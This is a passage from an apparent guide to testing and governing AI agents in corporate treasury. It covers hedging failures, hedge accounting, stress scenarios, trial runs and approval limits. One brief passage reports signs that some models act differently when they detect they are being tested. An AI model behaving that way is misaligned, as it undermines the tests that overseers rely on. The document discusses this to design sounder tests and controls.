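Zeidan and Rodrigues, in *The Failure of Risk Management for Non-Financial Companies*, estimate that Aracruz needed a hedge of about $1.8 billion in 2008 to cancel the effect of dollar movements on one year's operating profit. Nearly all its revenue but only about a quarter of its costs were in dollars, so a 1% move in the dollar changed that profit by about 5%. The model is crude and ignores uncertainty about sales, but Aracruz's actual position reached about $7 billion in the second quarter, much too far from the estimate for the model's crudeness to explain.

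Zeidan and Rodrigues put the loss at $2.13 billion, while Vervloet and Garcia give 2.13 billion reais, or about half as much. Dollars are more likely, because the company had already announced a loss of 1.95 billion reais at the start of October, and the dollar rose another 10% that month.

At the end of September 2008, the Brazilian food company Sadia had agreed to sell dollars with a face value only $132.5 million higher than that of the dollars it had agreed to buy. With the doubling clauses included, the gap was $2.36 billion. A reviewer or program that only added up face values would have missed most of the position. A test has to recalculate what the company would owe at many different exchange rates, and whoever approves a hedge needs to see those results first.

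Both companies had risk policies. Sadia admitted that its finance department had gone beyond what was necessary for protection. Aracruz's finance director insisted that he had reported to the finance committee every month, but the company's management denied knowing about the trades. Software that compared the real position with the policy each day might have caught the problem early. Brazil's development bank estimated that around 200 companies were in similar trouble. Many of them needed dollars at once, which also matters for stress tests.

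### What to document when a hedge begins

Hedge accounting changes when a hedge's gains and losses appear in reported profit. Without it, Corvo's forward could show a loss this quarter while the matching gain on Corvo's sales doesn't appear until the next. Hedge accounting keeps the part of the forward's gain or loss that offsets the hedged risk in equity until the sales affect profit. It is optional, and a hedge that qualifies for it may still be a poor decision.

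IFRS 9, the international standard, requires formal documents when the hedging relationship begins. The Australian version, AASB's *Hedge accounting*, has the same wording on this point as the international text in Better Regulation's *Qualifying criteria for hedge accounting* (2017). The documents must cover:

- the company's risk management objective and its strategy for this hedge
- the hedging contract and the exposure it covers
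- the kind of risk, such as a fall in the dollar
- how the company will check that the hedge works, including why it might not offset the exposure fully and how the company set the ratio.

The US standard, ASC 815, has similar requirements. Timing matters because a company that wrote the documents later could choose whichever exposure gave it the accounting result it wanted, according to the passage of the standard reproduced in Deloitte's *Hedge Designation Documentation*. Language models make this easier, because they can write a convincing reason for almost any trade afterwards. The system should therefore save the forecast, the hedge ratio and the reason before it trades, in a record that it can't edit.

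Under IFRS 9 a forecast sale must also be "highly probable", so Corvo might be able to include only the first $30 million of its receipts. If it had included $40 million and then stopped expecting $10 million of those sales, the hedge's gain or loss on that $10 million would move immediately from equity to profit or loss. If those sales had become less likely but Corvo still expected them, the gain or loss would stay in equity. A system that monitors the hedge has to distinguish between these cases.

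Companies often struggle to prove that a forecast sale is highly probable. IASB's *Feedback analysis* (2026), a staff paper from the body that writes the international accounting rules, reports that most respondents thought the hedging rules worked as intended, but many found parts of them difficult, including the "highly probable" test and adjustments to existing hedges. A good backtest of the sales forecast might help with the test, since it gives the auditor a record of the forecast's past accuracy rather than just an opinion.

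Hedge accounting is harder for systems that change their hedges often. IFRS 9 doesn't let a company drop hedge accounting just because it wants to, but the accounting ends if the company closes the contract. The gain or loss so far then usually stays in equity until the sale, and someone has to track it. Weekly changes could leave Corvo with 26 of these amounts for one exposure, and each new forward would need its own documents. In an exposure draft, the IASB (2025) accepts that the current rules assume a stable match between hedge and exposure. Its proposed alternative is for interest-rate risk, so it wouldn't help with Corvo's dollar exposure.

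Amendments to hedge accounting rules will give US companies some relief. They aim to prevent what Heads Up (2025), a Deloitte newsletter, calls unintuitive ends to hedge accounting. The amendments apply to public companies for financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, according to EY (2025), and companies can adopt them earlier. Companies will still have to document each hedge at its start.

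Corvo could avoid much of this work by keeping a core hedge of $25 million fixed and letting the system recommend additions only as retailers confirm their orders. IFRS 9 also generally excludes contracts from hedge accounting if the company is, on balance, selling options. A target forward like Aracruz's would probably not qualify, which is a useful warning even for a company that doesn't care about hedge accounting.

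### Research on AI hedging

Very little research from 2025 and 2026 examines whether machine learning or language models can hedge well for non-financial companies. *AWARE-FX* (2026) is about corporate currency hedging, but it measures what companies disclose and doesn't choose any hedges. The simulated finance chiefs in the study by Han and colleagues could raise money but had no currency risk to manage.

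Most of the nearby work is about investors, traders and banks:

- *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) studies agents that learn to hedge options on the S&P 500 share index from real market data.
- *Optimal strategy and deep hedging for share repurchase programs* (2026) takes the side of a bank that buys back a client's shares. It finds that planning the purchases and the hedge together works much better than planning them separately.
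- *MultiHedge* (2026) has a language model classify market conditions and propose how to divide an investment portfolio. Ordinary code checks the proposals against budget, cash and risk limits, and can overrule them when losses build up.
- *Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning* (2025) trains agents to trade gas futures.

None of this shows that an agent would hedge well for Corvo. An option dealer knows exactly what it has sold and can adjust its hedge every day, whereas Corvo doesn't know whether its customers will pay $50 million or $30 million, and skill with options won't help it find out. A trading agent is an even worse guide, because it is designed to profit from price moves, which a hedging agent shouldn't try to do. MultiHedge's separate checks are worth copying, though, because they don't depend on the language model staying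 within its limits.

A more useful study would compare an agent's hedges with a fixed 80% hedge, using several years of one company's sales forecasts as they stood at the time, its actual receipts, and the exchange rates. Any multinational that has kept its old forecasts could run it.

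## Running stress scenarios and live trials

Ferncliff's data checks, forecasting model, borrowing recommendations and hedges could each pass their own tests, and the system could still borrow the wrong amount. Many of the remaining faults are in the connections between the parts. The forecasting model might give a range of $16 million to $24 million for Thursday's cash, while the borrowing software reads only the middle figure. Or the bank's portal might time out after the software requests a $5 million loan, so the software sends the request again and Ferncliff borrows $10 million.

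Small error rates also add up across steps. If the data, forecast, recommendation and execution are each right on 99% of days, and their errors are independent, all four are right on about 96% of days (0.99⁴). That leaves about ten days with at least one error in a working year of 250, or fewer if later steps catch some earlier mistakes.

### Testing the whole chain

To test all the steps together, Ferncliff needs a copy of its treasury system connected to a practice version of the bank's portal. The tester loads data from an ordinary past day, changes one thing, and lets the system run through to the loan request or payment file. She saves the output of every step so that if the final action is wrong, she can find where the mistake began.

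A November white paper from Deutsche Bank and Ant Digital Technologies (2026) recommends a three-layer design that the International Monetary Fund proposed. An AI agent chooses an action, a layer of fixed rules checks whether the action is allowed, and a settlement layer moves the money. This separation also helps with testing. A well-behaved agent rarely requests anything forbidden, so testing only through the agent may never show whether the rules work. Testers should also send a forbidden request, such as a $50 million loan, directly to the rules layer.

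### Seven scenarios

Ferncliff should write down what counts as a pass before it runs a scenario, because almost any response is easy to justify afterwards.

| Scenario | What the tester changes | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| A major customer pays 60 days late | Moves a $15 million receipt | The forecast shows the new low point that day, and the system proposes funding for the whole gap |
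| A bank withdraws a credit line | Cuts the available credit to zero | The system stops counting on the line, recalculates and tells the treasurer within an hour |
| A bank stops processing payments | Makes one bank's practice portal ignore every instruction | Wages and taxes go out on time from another bank, and nothing goes out twice when the first bank recovers |
| A currency jump brings margin calls | Moves the exchange rate 10% overnight | Ferncliff pays the calls on time and stays above its buffer, and the system doesn't enlarge the hedge to win back the loss |
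| A data feed freezes | Sends yesterday's balances with today's date | The system detects the repeat and takes no action that depends on those balances |
| A forged instruction arrives | Emails a request to change a supplier's bank details | No money goes to the new account, the treasurer gets a warning, and the real supplier still receives its payment |
| Two of these happen together | Combines events that could plausibly coincide | Cash stays above a floor that the board chose in advance, and the system passes both individual tests |

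A system that stops and calls the treasurer whenever anything looks odd would pass several of these tests but be useless in practice. The tester should therefore include ordinary days that contain harmless oddities, such as a customer paying two days late, and count needless stops as failures.

### A late customer and a lost credit line

The most useful combinations to test are events that make each other more likely. A bank may cut Ferncliff's credit line because it hears that Ferncliff's biggest customer is in trouble. Many Brazilian companies needed dollars at once in 2008, so a company that tests margin calls should also test them in a scenario where credit is scarce.

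Suppose Ferncliff begins week 1 with $30 million in cash and an unused credit line of $20 million. Its buffer is $25 million, and its system may borrow up to $10 million without approval. For combined scenarios, the board accepts a floor of $20 million so that the company can use part of its buffer in an emergency.

A customer is due to pay $15 million in week 1. Apart from that payment, cash falls by $8 million, $4 million and $8 million in the first three weeks, then rises by $4 million in each of the next two. If the customer pays on time, cash never ends a week below $25 million. In the test, the customer says on the first Monday that it will pay 60 days late. On the third Monday, the bank withdraws the unused part of Ferncliff's credit line.

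The table shows cash at the end of each week under two systems, ignoring interest.

| Week | Cash with no action | System that borrows for the whole gap | System that borrows for one week at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22m | Borrows $10m and asks the treasurer for $5m more: $32m | Borrows $3m: $25m |
| 2 | $18m | Borrows the $5m after she approves it: $33m | Borrows $4m: $25m |
| 3 | $10m | Reports the lost credit line: $25m | Requests $8m and the bank refuses: $17m |
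| 4 | $14m | Takes no action: $29m | Warns that cash is below the buffer: $21m |
| 5 | $18m | Takes no action: $33m | Takes no action: $25m |

For two weeks, borrowing one week at a time looks better because it costs less and keeps cash exactly at the buffer. It then fails because the request for more money comes too late, which is much the same reason that most models failed in EnterpriseArena's downturn. Borrowing for the whole gap costs about $140,000 in interest at 6%, less whatever the spare cash earns. Neither system predicted the bank's decision, but the one that borrowed for the whole gap acted on a shortfall that Ferncliff already knew about on the first Monday.

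The result also depends on the treasurer. If she did not approve the extra $5 million, cash would fall to $20 million in week 3, which is exactly the floor. A realistic test therefore includes her, and at least one run should take place while she is on holiday.

The result also depends on the loan agreement. If the bank can demand immediate repayment of money Ferncliff has already borrowed, both systems end week 3 with $10 million and fail.

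### Working back from an empty account

An ordinary stress test estimates how an event would affect cash, while a reverse stress test assumes the company has run out of cash and works back to what could have caused it.

Under its original plan, Ferncliff's lowest point is week 3, with $25 million in cash and $20 million of unused credit. It could lose up to $45 million that week and still pay its bills. The late customer and the lost credit line would together take away $35 million, so Ferncliff would survive both with $10 million left.

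But suppose the bank that provides the credit line also holds $15 million of Ferncliff's cash, the most its policy allows at one bank. If that bank fails, Ferncliff loses access to $35 million at once. If the customer also pays late, Ferncliff is $5 million short. The seven scenarios could easily miss this because they treat a lost credit line and a bank outage as separate events. Ferncliff can reduce the risk cheaply by keeping its largest deposit and its credit line at different banks.

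The search should also cover the system's own possible actions. Suppose it is allowed to place money in 90-day deposits. In week 1, it could deposit $15 million at each of two banks, staying within the limit at each, and leave Ferncliff unable to pay its suppliers that week. Testing one transaction at a time wouldn't reveal this crisis, because it would result from a series of permitted actions.

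A reverse stress test doesn't measure how likely these combinations are, so the board still has to decide which ones are plausible enough to spend money on.

### Why a bank's stress test doesn't quite fit

Much of the detailed guidance on liquidity stress testing is for banks and investment funds. For example, an international standard requires large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. No regulator sets a similar requirement for Ferncliff, and copying the banks' version would miss some of Ferncliff's main risks.

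A 30-day stress test is too short for a company whose customer pays 60 days late. Thirteen weeks, a common horizon for corporate cash forecasts, would cover the delay. Banks can assume that a certain percentage of deposits will leave because they have thousands of depositors. Ferncliff has a few large customers, and each either pays or doesn't, so it should test each one separately. It should also assume that its bank will refuse to lend under a promised credit line, although banks assume in their own tests that clients will draw on these lines.

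Ferncliff can't borrow from a central bank, but it can ask a supplier to wait a week for payment. It might lose some goodwill by doing so, whereas a bank that asked its depositors to wait would probably cause a run.

The closest thing to general guidance for ordinary companies is the going-concern assessment in their annual accounts. International accounting standards require management to judge whether the company can keep operating for at least twelve months after the balance sheet date. The standards don't prescribe scenarios like the seven above, but a treasurer can use the same scenarios for both the stress tests and the going-concern assessment. The treasurer still needs weekly figures, because a company can look healthy over twelve months and be unable to pay wages in week 3.

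### Trial running

Stress scenarios test the system on invented bad days. In a live trial, the system makes decisions on real days alongside the existing process but doesn't carry them out. PYMNTS's *Why CFOs Are Letting AI Agents Touch Their Cash — Carefully* says companies already test systems in parallel with manual processes before trusting them. It doesn't say how long the trials last or what they have shown.

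At Ferncliff, the system would read the live data every morning and save its decision. The treasurer would make her own decision without seeing the system's, because otherwise she might simply agree with it. A reviewer would later compare the two. A disagreement isn't necessarily the system's mistake, so the reviewer would have to judge both decisions on what was known that morning.

A trial run can't fully test how the system deals with its own mistakes. If the system would have borrowed nothing on Monday but the treasurer borrowed $5 million, the system starts Tuesday with the balance that her decision produced. Ferncliff can partly fix this by keeping a second set of balances that shows what cash would have been under the system's decisions. Even then, nobody knows whether the bank would have agreed to a loan that the system never requested.

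Trial running also leaves out the execution step, so the next stage is a live trial with small amounts, such as $1,000 transfers between Ferncliff's own accounts. A portal can time out on a $1,000 transfer just as it can on a $5 million one, so the live trial would catch some duplicate requests and missed cut-off times. It might not catch problems with the bank's extra checks on large payments.

### What a clean year proves

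Suppose the system goes through 250 working days, about a year, without a breach. A breach here means a decision that would have broken the treasury policy. If the true chance of a breach on any day is *p*, the chance of *n* clean days in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/250 = 1.2%

A system that breaches policy on 1.2% of days, or about three times a year, would still have about a one in twenty chance of going a full year without a breach.

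| Days without a breach | 95% upper bound on the daily rate | Breaches a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 12 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Fewer than 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every four years |

Showing that the breach rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 working days, or twelve years, without a breach. In general, after a trial with no breaches, about three could still occur in the next period of the same length.

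Counting decisions instead of days doesn't solve this problem. If the system makes 20 decisions a day, a clean year contains 5,000 of them, and the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 3/5,000, or 0.06% per decision. But the system will make another 5,000 decisions next year, so a failure rate of 0.06% would still mean three failures.

The calculation assumes that days are independent and equally risky, which they often aren't. If the system goes wrong only at quarter-ends, when taxes, bonuses and loan repayments all fall due, a year contains only four useful tests. After four clean quarter-ends, the upper bound on the failure rate at the next one is 53%.

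It also doesn't measure the size of a breach. Three breaches that each leave cash $10,000 below the buffer hardly matter compared with one $10 million payment to a criminal.

### After a model update

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, so a new version of the model restarts the count. If the supplier updates the model every three months, no version runs for much more than 60 days, and even a record with no breaches can't rule out a rate of about twelve a year. Changes to the model's instructions, data sources or tools can matter just as much. A company should ask whether its supplier can keep one version running throughout the trial and whether it will announce changes in advance.

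Ferncliff can save the inputs from every day of the trial and run the new version on them, along with all the scenarios. This might take a few hours instead of a year. Someone then reviews every decision that changed. The rerun is weaker evidence than a trial on new days, especially if Ferncliff has already adjusted the system to do well on the old ones, but it should catch many of the obvious problems. If the system uses a language model, Ferncliff needs to rerun each day several times because the same input can produce different decisions.

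### What simulations add and what they miss

A year-long trial may not include a single withdrawn credit line or frozen data feed. Simulations have to cover these rare events, and can include many versions of each. If the system passes 30 varied versions of the forged instruction, its failure rate on similar forgeries could still be as high as about 10%, but Ferncliff might have learned nothing about forgeries from the trial alone.

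Simulations can't show how often the events they model happen, and they include only the problems that somebody thought of. The simulated bank also tends to be easier to deal with than a real one. It accepts or refuses a loan immediately, whereas a real bank might leave the request under review for two days.

A model may also act differently if it can tell it is being tested. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, referred to signs of this in some models, according to cash.ch's *KI-Agenten können laut Notenbankerin die Marktvolatilität in Stressphasen steigern*. Test data should therefore look like real data, with believable supplier names and amounts and no "test" in the file name.

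### When many agents act alike

The simulations above also assume that other companies don't react. If Ferncliff's system moves $10 million out of a bank after bad news, the withdrawal will hardly affect the bank. If the systems of 1,000 companies do the same within an hour, the bank loses $10 billion in deposits, even if every system followed its own policy. According to BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?*, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has warned that agents could move deposits faster than banks can manage.

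PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026) describes the same danger in corporate treasuries. Agents with similar models and goals could all move cash, buy hedges or delay payments in response to the same signal. PYMNTS attributes the warning to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank.

The summary of the original German article, the Bundesbank's *Agentic Payments* (21 September 2026), is more cautious. It lists "possible" herd behaviour by similar agents as one of several risks, alongside wrong decisions, manipulation, cyberattacks and unclear liability. The article covers payments in general, with liquidity management as one use. The Bundesbank also says that agentic payments have only a small market share and are mostly at an early stage. The warning is therefore best read as an argument about what could happen, since there are still too few of these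 agents for anyone to have seen thousands of them move together.

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, published by the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated a fund whose investors were independent AI agents, each deciding whether to withdraw its money. The agents that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, all withdrew, even when the fund was healthy. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which an agent that once lost money by staying in avoids staying in again, and so never learns that it is usually safe.

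In a simplified game about fund investors, agents built on language models never withdrew when the fund was healthy. When its condition was middling, they struggled to coordinate and their behaviour was hard to predict. The first result is mildly reassuring for treasuries, because most treasury agents now on sale are built on language models. But the game was about fund investors rather than treasuries, and a run on a healthy fund is only one kind of herd behaviour.

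The consistency of o3's answers in Aldasoro and Desai's first scenario suggests the opposite. If ten companies had asked it the same question, it would probably have told all of them to hold back their small payments. If those companies owed money to one another, each could end up waiting for cash that another was holding back. Real companies have different balances and policies, so o3's advice to them would vary more than its answers to one repeated question.

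Central banks are still trying to find out how serious the problem is. The Bank of England is studying it with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, according to cash.ch. The Bundesbank interview *Why AI poses a threat to the financial markets* describes a project at the Bank for International Settlements that lets central banks observe how AI agents process information.

Ferncliff can't find out what other companies' agents will do, but it can rerun its scenarios assuming those agents all react as its own does. Selling an investment might then take three days instead of one, the exchange rate might move another 5% before the hedge goes through, and customers might hold back their payments. If Ferncliff stays above its floor only when its system acts before everyone else's, the scenario should count as a fail.

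## Deciding which actions the system may take alone

Suppose Maas, the Dutch furniture maker, has cleaned up its data, tested its system and finished a trial run. Its board must now decide what the system may do without human approval. PYMNTS's *BNY and Microsoft Let AI Agents Haggle Over Treasurys* reports that 32% of CFOs are highly interested in AI agents for treasury management, while 47% would give agents no access.

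Some people think a person should approve every action that matters. Others would let systems act alone within limits, and a third group would let them run the whole treasury. A fourth view is that fixed rules are already enough. Most people who publicly argue for one of these positions also sell something that fits it.

### People approve every action that matters

Kyriba's *Automating Treasury Decisions With AI & Human Oversight* advises companies to have a person approve anything that moves money, commits credit or changes a financial contract, even if the action is within the agent's limits. It would leave hedges, large payments and new payees to people however well the software performs, and would never let an agent draw on a credit line. Kyriba sells software that routes these approvals, so it has a commercial interest in this advice.

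The argument for human approval rests on judgement and accountability. When an ordinary rule breaks, a file usually fails to load and somebody notices. An AI agent faced with a case it can't handle can give a fluent, well-formatted answer that is wrong, and nobody may notice until the books don't balance. A treasurer may also know things the system doesn't, such as that the hotel chain's finance director has just resigned. And if the treasurer approved the loan, everyone knows whom to ask about it. Thomas Kikis of Standard Chartered, a bank with treasury clients, also thinks accountability should stay with treasury staff. In Financier Worldwide's *From insight to execution* (2026), he calls automatic sweeps and pre-approved hedges by AI "largely aspirational".

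Having a person approve every action can work in a very small business. The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* describes Kubrio, whose founder is its only employee. He plans to let an agent pay contractors, but only after he approves each payment.

Having a person approve each action works less well as the number of actions grows. If Maas's system makes 20 decisions a day and a proper check takes 15 minutes, checking them all takes five hours a day. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviews get worse when approval requests come too often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it impossible for people to approve each one once agents carry out long chains of actions.

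Kyriba's sample limits require two people to approve a transfer of less than $1 million between group companies, but many companies already make transfers within the group every night without that approval. Miarka (2026), in *Tech in corporate treasury*, reports from a survey of 142 large companies that zero balancing is common. In zero balancing, a bank empties local accounts into a central one on a standing instruction. Nobody approves each transfer, and there is no obvious reason to require it.

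### Systems act within limits

J.P. Morgan, which sells payment and cash services to treasuries, favours letting agents act within policy limits. It compares this to a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which the pilot sets the course and boundaries and the system makes constant small adjustments.

Speed and volume are the main reasons to let a system act alone. PYMNTS describes software that moves cash above a set balance into overnight deposits or money market funds, brings it back before payday, and passes larger moves to a person. If €3 million sits idle for a night when it could earn 2% a year, Maas loses about €164. That is too little to justify waking anyone up, but over 250 nights the loss comes to about €41,000.

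Even supporters of this approach seem reluctant to leave people out. In J.P. Morgan's main example, a currency hedge falls within the company's policy limits, but the system still queues it for the treasurer, who approves it in nine seconds. Treasury Today's *A glimpse into agentic treasury future* (2026) calls this a case study, but the company is unnamed and the story appears to be imagined. The treasurer has time to read the system's two-sentence summary but not to check the invoices behind it. She would need longer to catch an unsafe hedge, and her approval adds little if hedges within the limits are already safe.

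Limits that apply to one action at a time also protect less than they appear to. Ferncliff's two 90-day deposits were each within its limits, but together they could leave it unable to pay its suppliers. Corvo's hedging policy left room for a $15 million bet on the dollar. J.P. Morgan warns that a cautious system may send people so many exceptions that they approve them without reading them or go back to doing the work by hand.

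### Systems run treasury from end to end

Some sellers make bolder claims than HighRadius, whose goal is "fully autonomous" products. ChatFin's *Autonomous Treasury* describes a Singapore subsidiary that suddenly needs cash to pay a supplier. An AI agent compares a loan from a German subsidiary, a currency conversion and a local credit line. It picks the cheapest option and hedges the currency risk, all within milliseconds, and the treasurer finds out when she wakes up. PYMNTS's *Programmatic Treasury*, a press release from the payments company PhotonPay, describes a hypothetical agent that spots a price gap between three markets at 3 a.m. and places an order without human approval.

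Borrowing, investing and hedging affect one another, so a treasurer who reviews each separately once a day will miss some cheaper combinations. A system could calculate all three together every time a payment arrives.

Much of the benefit of letting a system act alone comes from moving the company's own cash to the right place, which is also the safest part of the job. Letting it borrow and sign hedges probably adds less income and much more risk, and a treasury rarely needs to borrow or hedge within milliseconds. Buying goods to exploit a price gap is trading, which most treasury policies would presumably forbid.

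Vendors' claims also go further than their products. In ITDigest's *Moment and Ramp Partner to Bring Institutional Cash Management to Finance Teams*, the two software companies say they are building toward a treasury that "runs itself". For now they offer an investment account that reinvests and rebalances automatically, and Ramp promises on its product page that money moves only when customers approve it.

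Aldasoro and Desai's agent only proposed payments, in invented scenarios. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Help Treasurers Move Faster* (2026) nevertheless uses their work as its first example when it reports that agents already perform core treasury functions autonomously.

### Fixed rules are enough

Hardly anyone is paid to tell companies that they don't need agents, so this approach has more users than advocates. The best-known user is Siemens, whose automatic transfers run on thresholds. In PYMNTS's *Modern Treasury Debuts AI Platform for B2B Payments*, Ram Sundaram, co-founder of the payments company TerraPay, argued for predictability, saying in 2025 that finance can't take chances on technology with "the freedom to go wrong". He was open to agents running by themselves, but only once they were completely reliable.

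Simple rules can do quite a lot. The Miller–Orr model, from 1966, sets a lower limit, a target and an upper limit for a company's cash. *Planning Optimal From the Firm Value Creation Perspective Levels of Operating Cash* (2013) gives the relationship between them:

upper limit = 3 × target − 2 × lower limit

If Maas has a lower limit of €15 million and a target of €18 million, its upper limit is €24 million. It does nothing while cash stays between the limits. At €24 million it invests €6 million, and at €15 million it raises €3 million. Under a later version, the Stone model, Maas would check its forecast for the next few days before acting, so it wouldn't invest €6 million on Monday if it needed the money for wages on Wednesday.

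Ordinary optimisation software also did well in a recent test. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at the payments company Ant International, simulated a company with five accounts. Forecasts improved during the day, but some transfer routes closed. A conventional optimiser that recalculated the best transfers from the latest forecast did better on average than agents that had learned by trial and error. Adding a rule to postpone any transfer that could wait improved the learning agent's results, and even those of a program that picked transfers at random.

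The accounts were invented, though, and the optimiser was given the cost of every transfer and shortfall, which a real treasurer would have to estimate. Fixed rules also depend on assumptions that can fail. For example, the simple cash policy that Salas-Molina and colleagues simulated assumes that unlimited money is available whenever the account needs topping up. Such rules can't respond to an email from the bank about reducing the credit line. An agent could, which is a reason to let it read emails and warn the treasurer, but doesn't justify letting it move the money.

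### What a review is worth

The disagreement is easier to settle for one action class at a time, meaning a group of actions with similar size, reversibility and risk. For each class, Maas can compare what a human review saves with what it costs. Review is worthwhile when

*e* × *r* × *L* > *h* + *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *b*

- *e* is the chance that the system's action is bad
- *r* is the share of bad actions that review catches
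- *L* is the loss that Maas avoids by catching one
- *h* is the cost of the reviewer's time
- *d* is the cost of the delay
- *f* is the chance that the reviewer blocks a good action
- *b* is the cost of blocking it.

The left side is the average loss that review prevents. Here are two examples with invented inputs, ignoring delay and wrongly blocked actions:

| | Transfer between own accounts | Hedge |
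|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad action (*e*) | 0.5% | 2% |
| Share that review catches (*r*) | 60% | 60% |
| Loss avoided (*L*) | €2,000 | €400,000 |
| Average loss that review prevents | €6 | €4,800 |
| Cost of review (*h*) | €15 | €300 |
| Result | Let it run alone | Review it |

The transfer would need review only if a mistake cost more than €5,000. The hedge needs review unless the system gets fewer than one in 800 hedges wrong. These break-even points are more useful than the results because Maas won't know its inputs precisely but may well know whether they are above or below break-even.

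The formula can also give a starting point for an approval limit. Suppose 0.2% of supplier payments are bad and review catches half of them. Checking a payment costs €10 in staff time and €20 in delay. Reviewers also wrongly block 1% of good payments, at a cost of €500 each, which adds about €5 per review. Each review then costs about €35 and prevents an average loss of 0.1% of *L*. If a bad payment is lost in full, *L* is the payment amount, and Maas should individually review payments above about €35,000.

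*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) makes a similar calculation for AI agents in general. It adds up the cost of passing decisions to people and a penalty for each mistake the agent makes alone. Decisions passed to people carry no penalty for mistakes, which in effect assumes that *r* is 100%. All the agent's mistakes also carry the same penalty, whereas in the example above a bad hedge costs 200 times as much as a bad transfer.

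Maas can measure *r* instead of assuming it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors in the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 12 out of 20, the estimate of *r* is 60%, but the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. The hedge needs review for every value in that range.

A quick approval can pass the test and still be a poor substitute for a proper review. If a nine-second approval catches 5% of bad hedges, it prevents an average loss of €400 and costs almost nothing. A proper review prevents another €4,400 in losses on average, for about €300.

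### Where the formula goes wrong

Averages are a bad guide when a single mistake could bankrupt the company. Suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance that a certain kind of transfer sends all €17 million of Maas's cash to the wrong place. With *r* at 60%, a review prevents an average loss of €102. If the review costs €300, Maas should skip it according to the formula. That would save about €200 per transfer on average, but a single error could leave Maas unable to pay anyone.

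Part of the problem is that €17 million is too low for *L*. If bankruptcy would destroy a business worth €100 million, the review prevents an average loss of €600 and is worthwhile. But nobody can show by testing that the chance is one in 100,000 rather than one in 10,000. Whatever the formula gives, Maas should therefore have a person approve any action that could take cash below its floor, alone or together with others already under way.

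Another failure comes from repeating one error across many small payments. Say the system pays 400 suppliers €2,000 each, and a corrupted file directs all the payments to the wrong accounts. Each payment is far below the €35,000 limit, so nobody reviews any of them, and Maas loses €800,000.

Reviewing the 400 actions separately would cost too much, as the formula correctly showed, because each review would cost €35 and prevent an average loss of €2. But if the errors come from shared faults, one check of the whole file could catch them all. That check might cost €50 and would prevent an average loss of about €800 (0.2% × 50% × €800,000). Maas should apply the formula to the whole batch when the actions in it have a common source.

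*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) uses the term "cross-layer cascade" for a failure that starts in one part of a system and spreads to others. At Maas, one wrong balance could lead to a wrong deposit, an unnecessary loan and a mistimed payment on the same morning. An *L* calculated for the deposit alone would leave out most of the damage.

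The most common difficulty will be that nobody knows *e*. As with clean days in a trial run, *n* actions without a mistake can't rule out an error rate of about 3/*n*. Ignoring delay and wrongly blocked actions, review stops being worthwhile when *e* falls below *h*/(*r* × *L*). To be reasonably sure of that, Maas needs

*n* > 3 × *r* × *L* / *h*

For the transfers, that is 240 actions without a mistake, which Maas could record in 12 working days at 20 a day. For the hedges it is 2,400, which would take 48 years for a company that makes 50 hedges a year. This is probably the best argument for treating the two differently, because even if the system is excellent at hedging, Maas has no practical way to prove it from its own record.

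### Reversibility, detectability and time

Because its inputs are so uncertain, the formula shouldn't decide alone. Maas should also ask three questions about each action class.

Before letting the system take an action alone, Maas should consider whether the action can be undone. If the system moves €500,000 to the wrong Maas account, Maas can usually move the money back the next day. If it pays a criminal, the money may be gone within minutes. Many actions fall between these two cases. For example, Maas can close a forward contract early at the market price, but it may take a large loss.

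Maas should also ask whether it would notice a mistake in time to undo it. If not, a reversible action isn't much safer than an irreversible one. A wrong transfer shows up in the next morning's balances, but if the system hedges too much, Maas might not find out for six months, when its customers pay less than expected.

Finally, it should ask whether a person could decide before the deadline. Liu and colleagues prove that if the benefit of waiting for better information is at least as large as the loss from delay, the only decisions worth making now are about options that are about to expire. Suppose the cut-off for sending money to Maas's British account is 3 p.m., a new forecast arrives at 4 p.m., and deposits stay open until 5 p.m. At 2 p.m., someone has to decide on the British transfer, but the deposit can wait for the forecast and for the treasurer to get back from a meeting.

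Few treasury decisions are so urgent that there is no time to consult anyone. For those that are, Maas should choose a safe default in advance, such as leaving the cash where it is.

If an action is hard to reverse and a mistake would stay hidden, a person should approve it, even if the formula would let the system act alone. The formula is a reasonable guide when Maas can spot and reverse a mistake within a day or two.

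### Authority for each action class

Applied to Maas, these tests give something like this:

| Action class | Can Maas undo it? | When would a mistake show? | Is there time to ask? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers between own accounts | Usually, by the next working day | The next morning | Often not, at night | The system acts alone, up to a limit per transfer and per day |
| Short deposits | Overnight ones end the next day; longer ones may lock the cash in | When cash runs short | Usually | Alone for overnight deposits at approved banks; a person approves longer ones |
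| Supplier payments | Rarely | When a supplier complains, perhaps weeks later | Yes | A person approves each batch, and separately checks large payments and new bank details |
| Credit-line drawings | Yes, by repaying, at the cost of some interest | Within days | Usually | A person approves at first; later, alone up to a small limit |
| Hedges | At the market price | Perhaps months later | Nearly always | The system recommends and a person approves |
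| New debt | Slowly and at a high cost | Perhaps years later | Yes | The system compares offers; people negotiate and decide |
| Policy changes | Yes, but not the actions already taken under the new policy | Perhaps never | Yes | The board decides, and the system can't edit its own limits |

A real permission needs more detail than the last column gives. In September 2026, PYMNTS wrote that a permission should define what the system may move, between which accounts, at what thresholds and with what human oversight.

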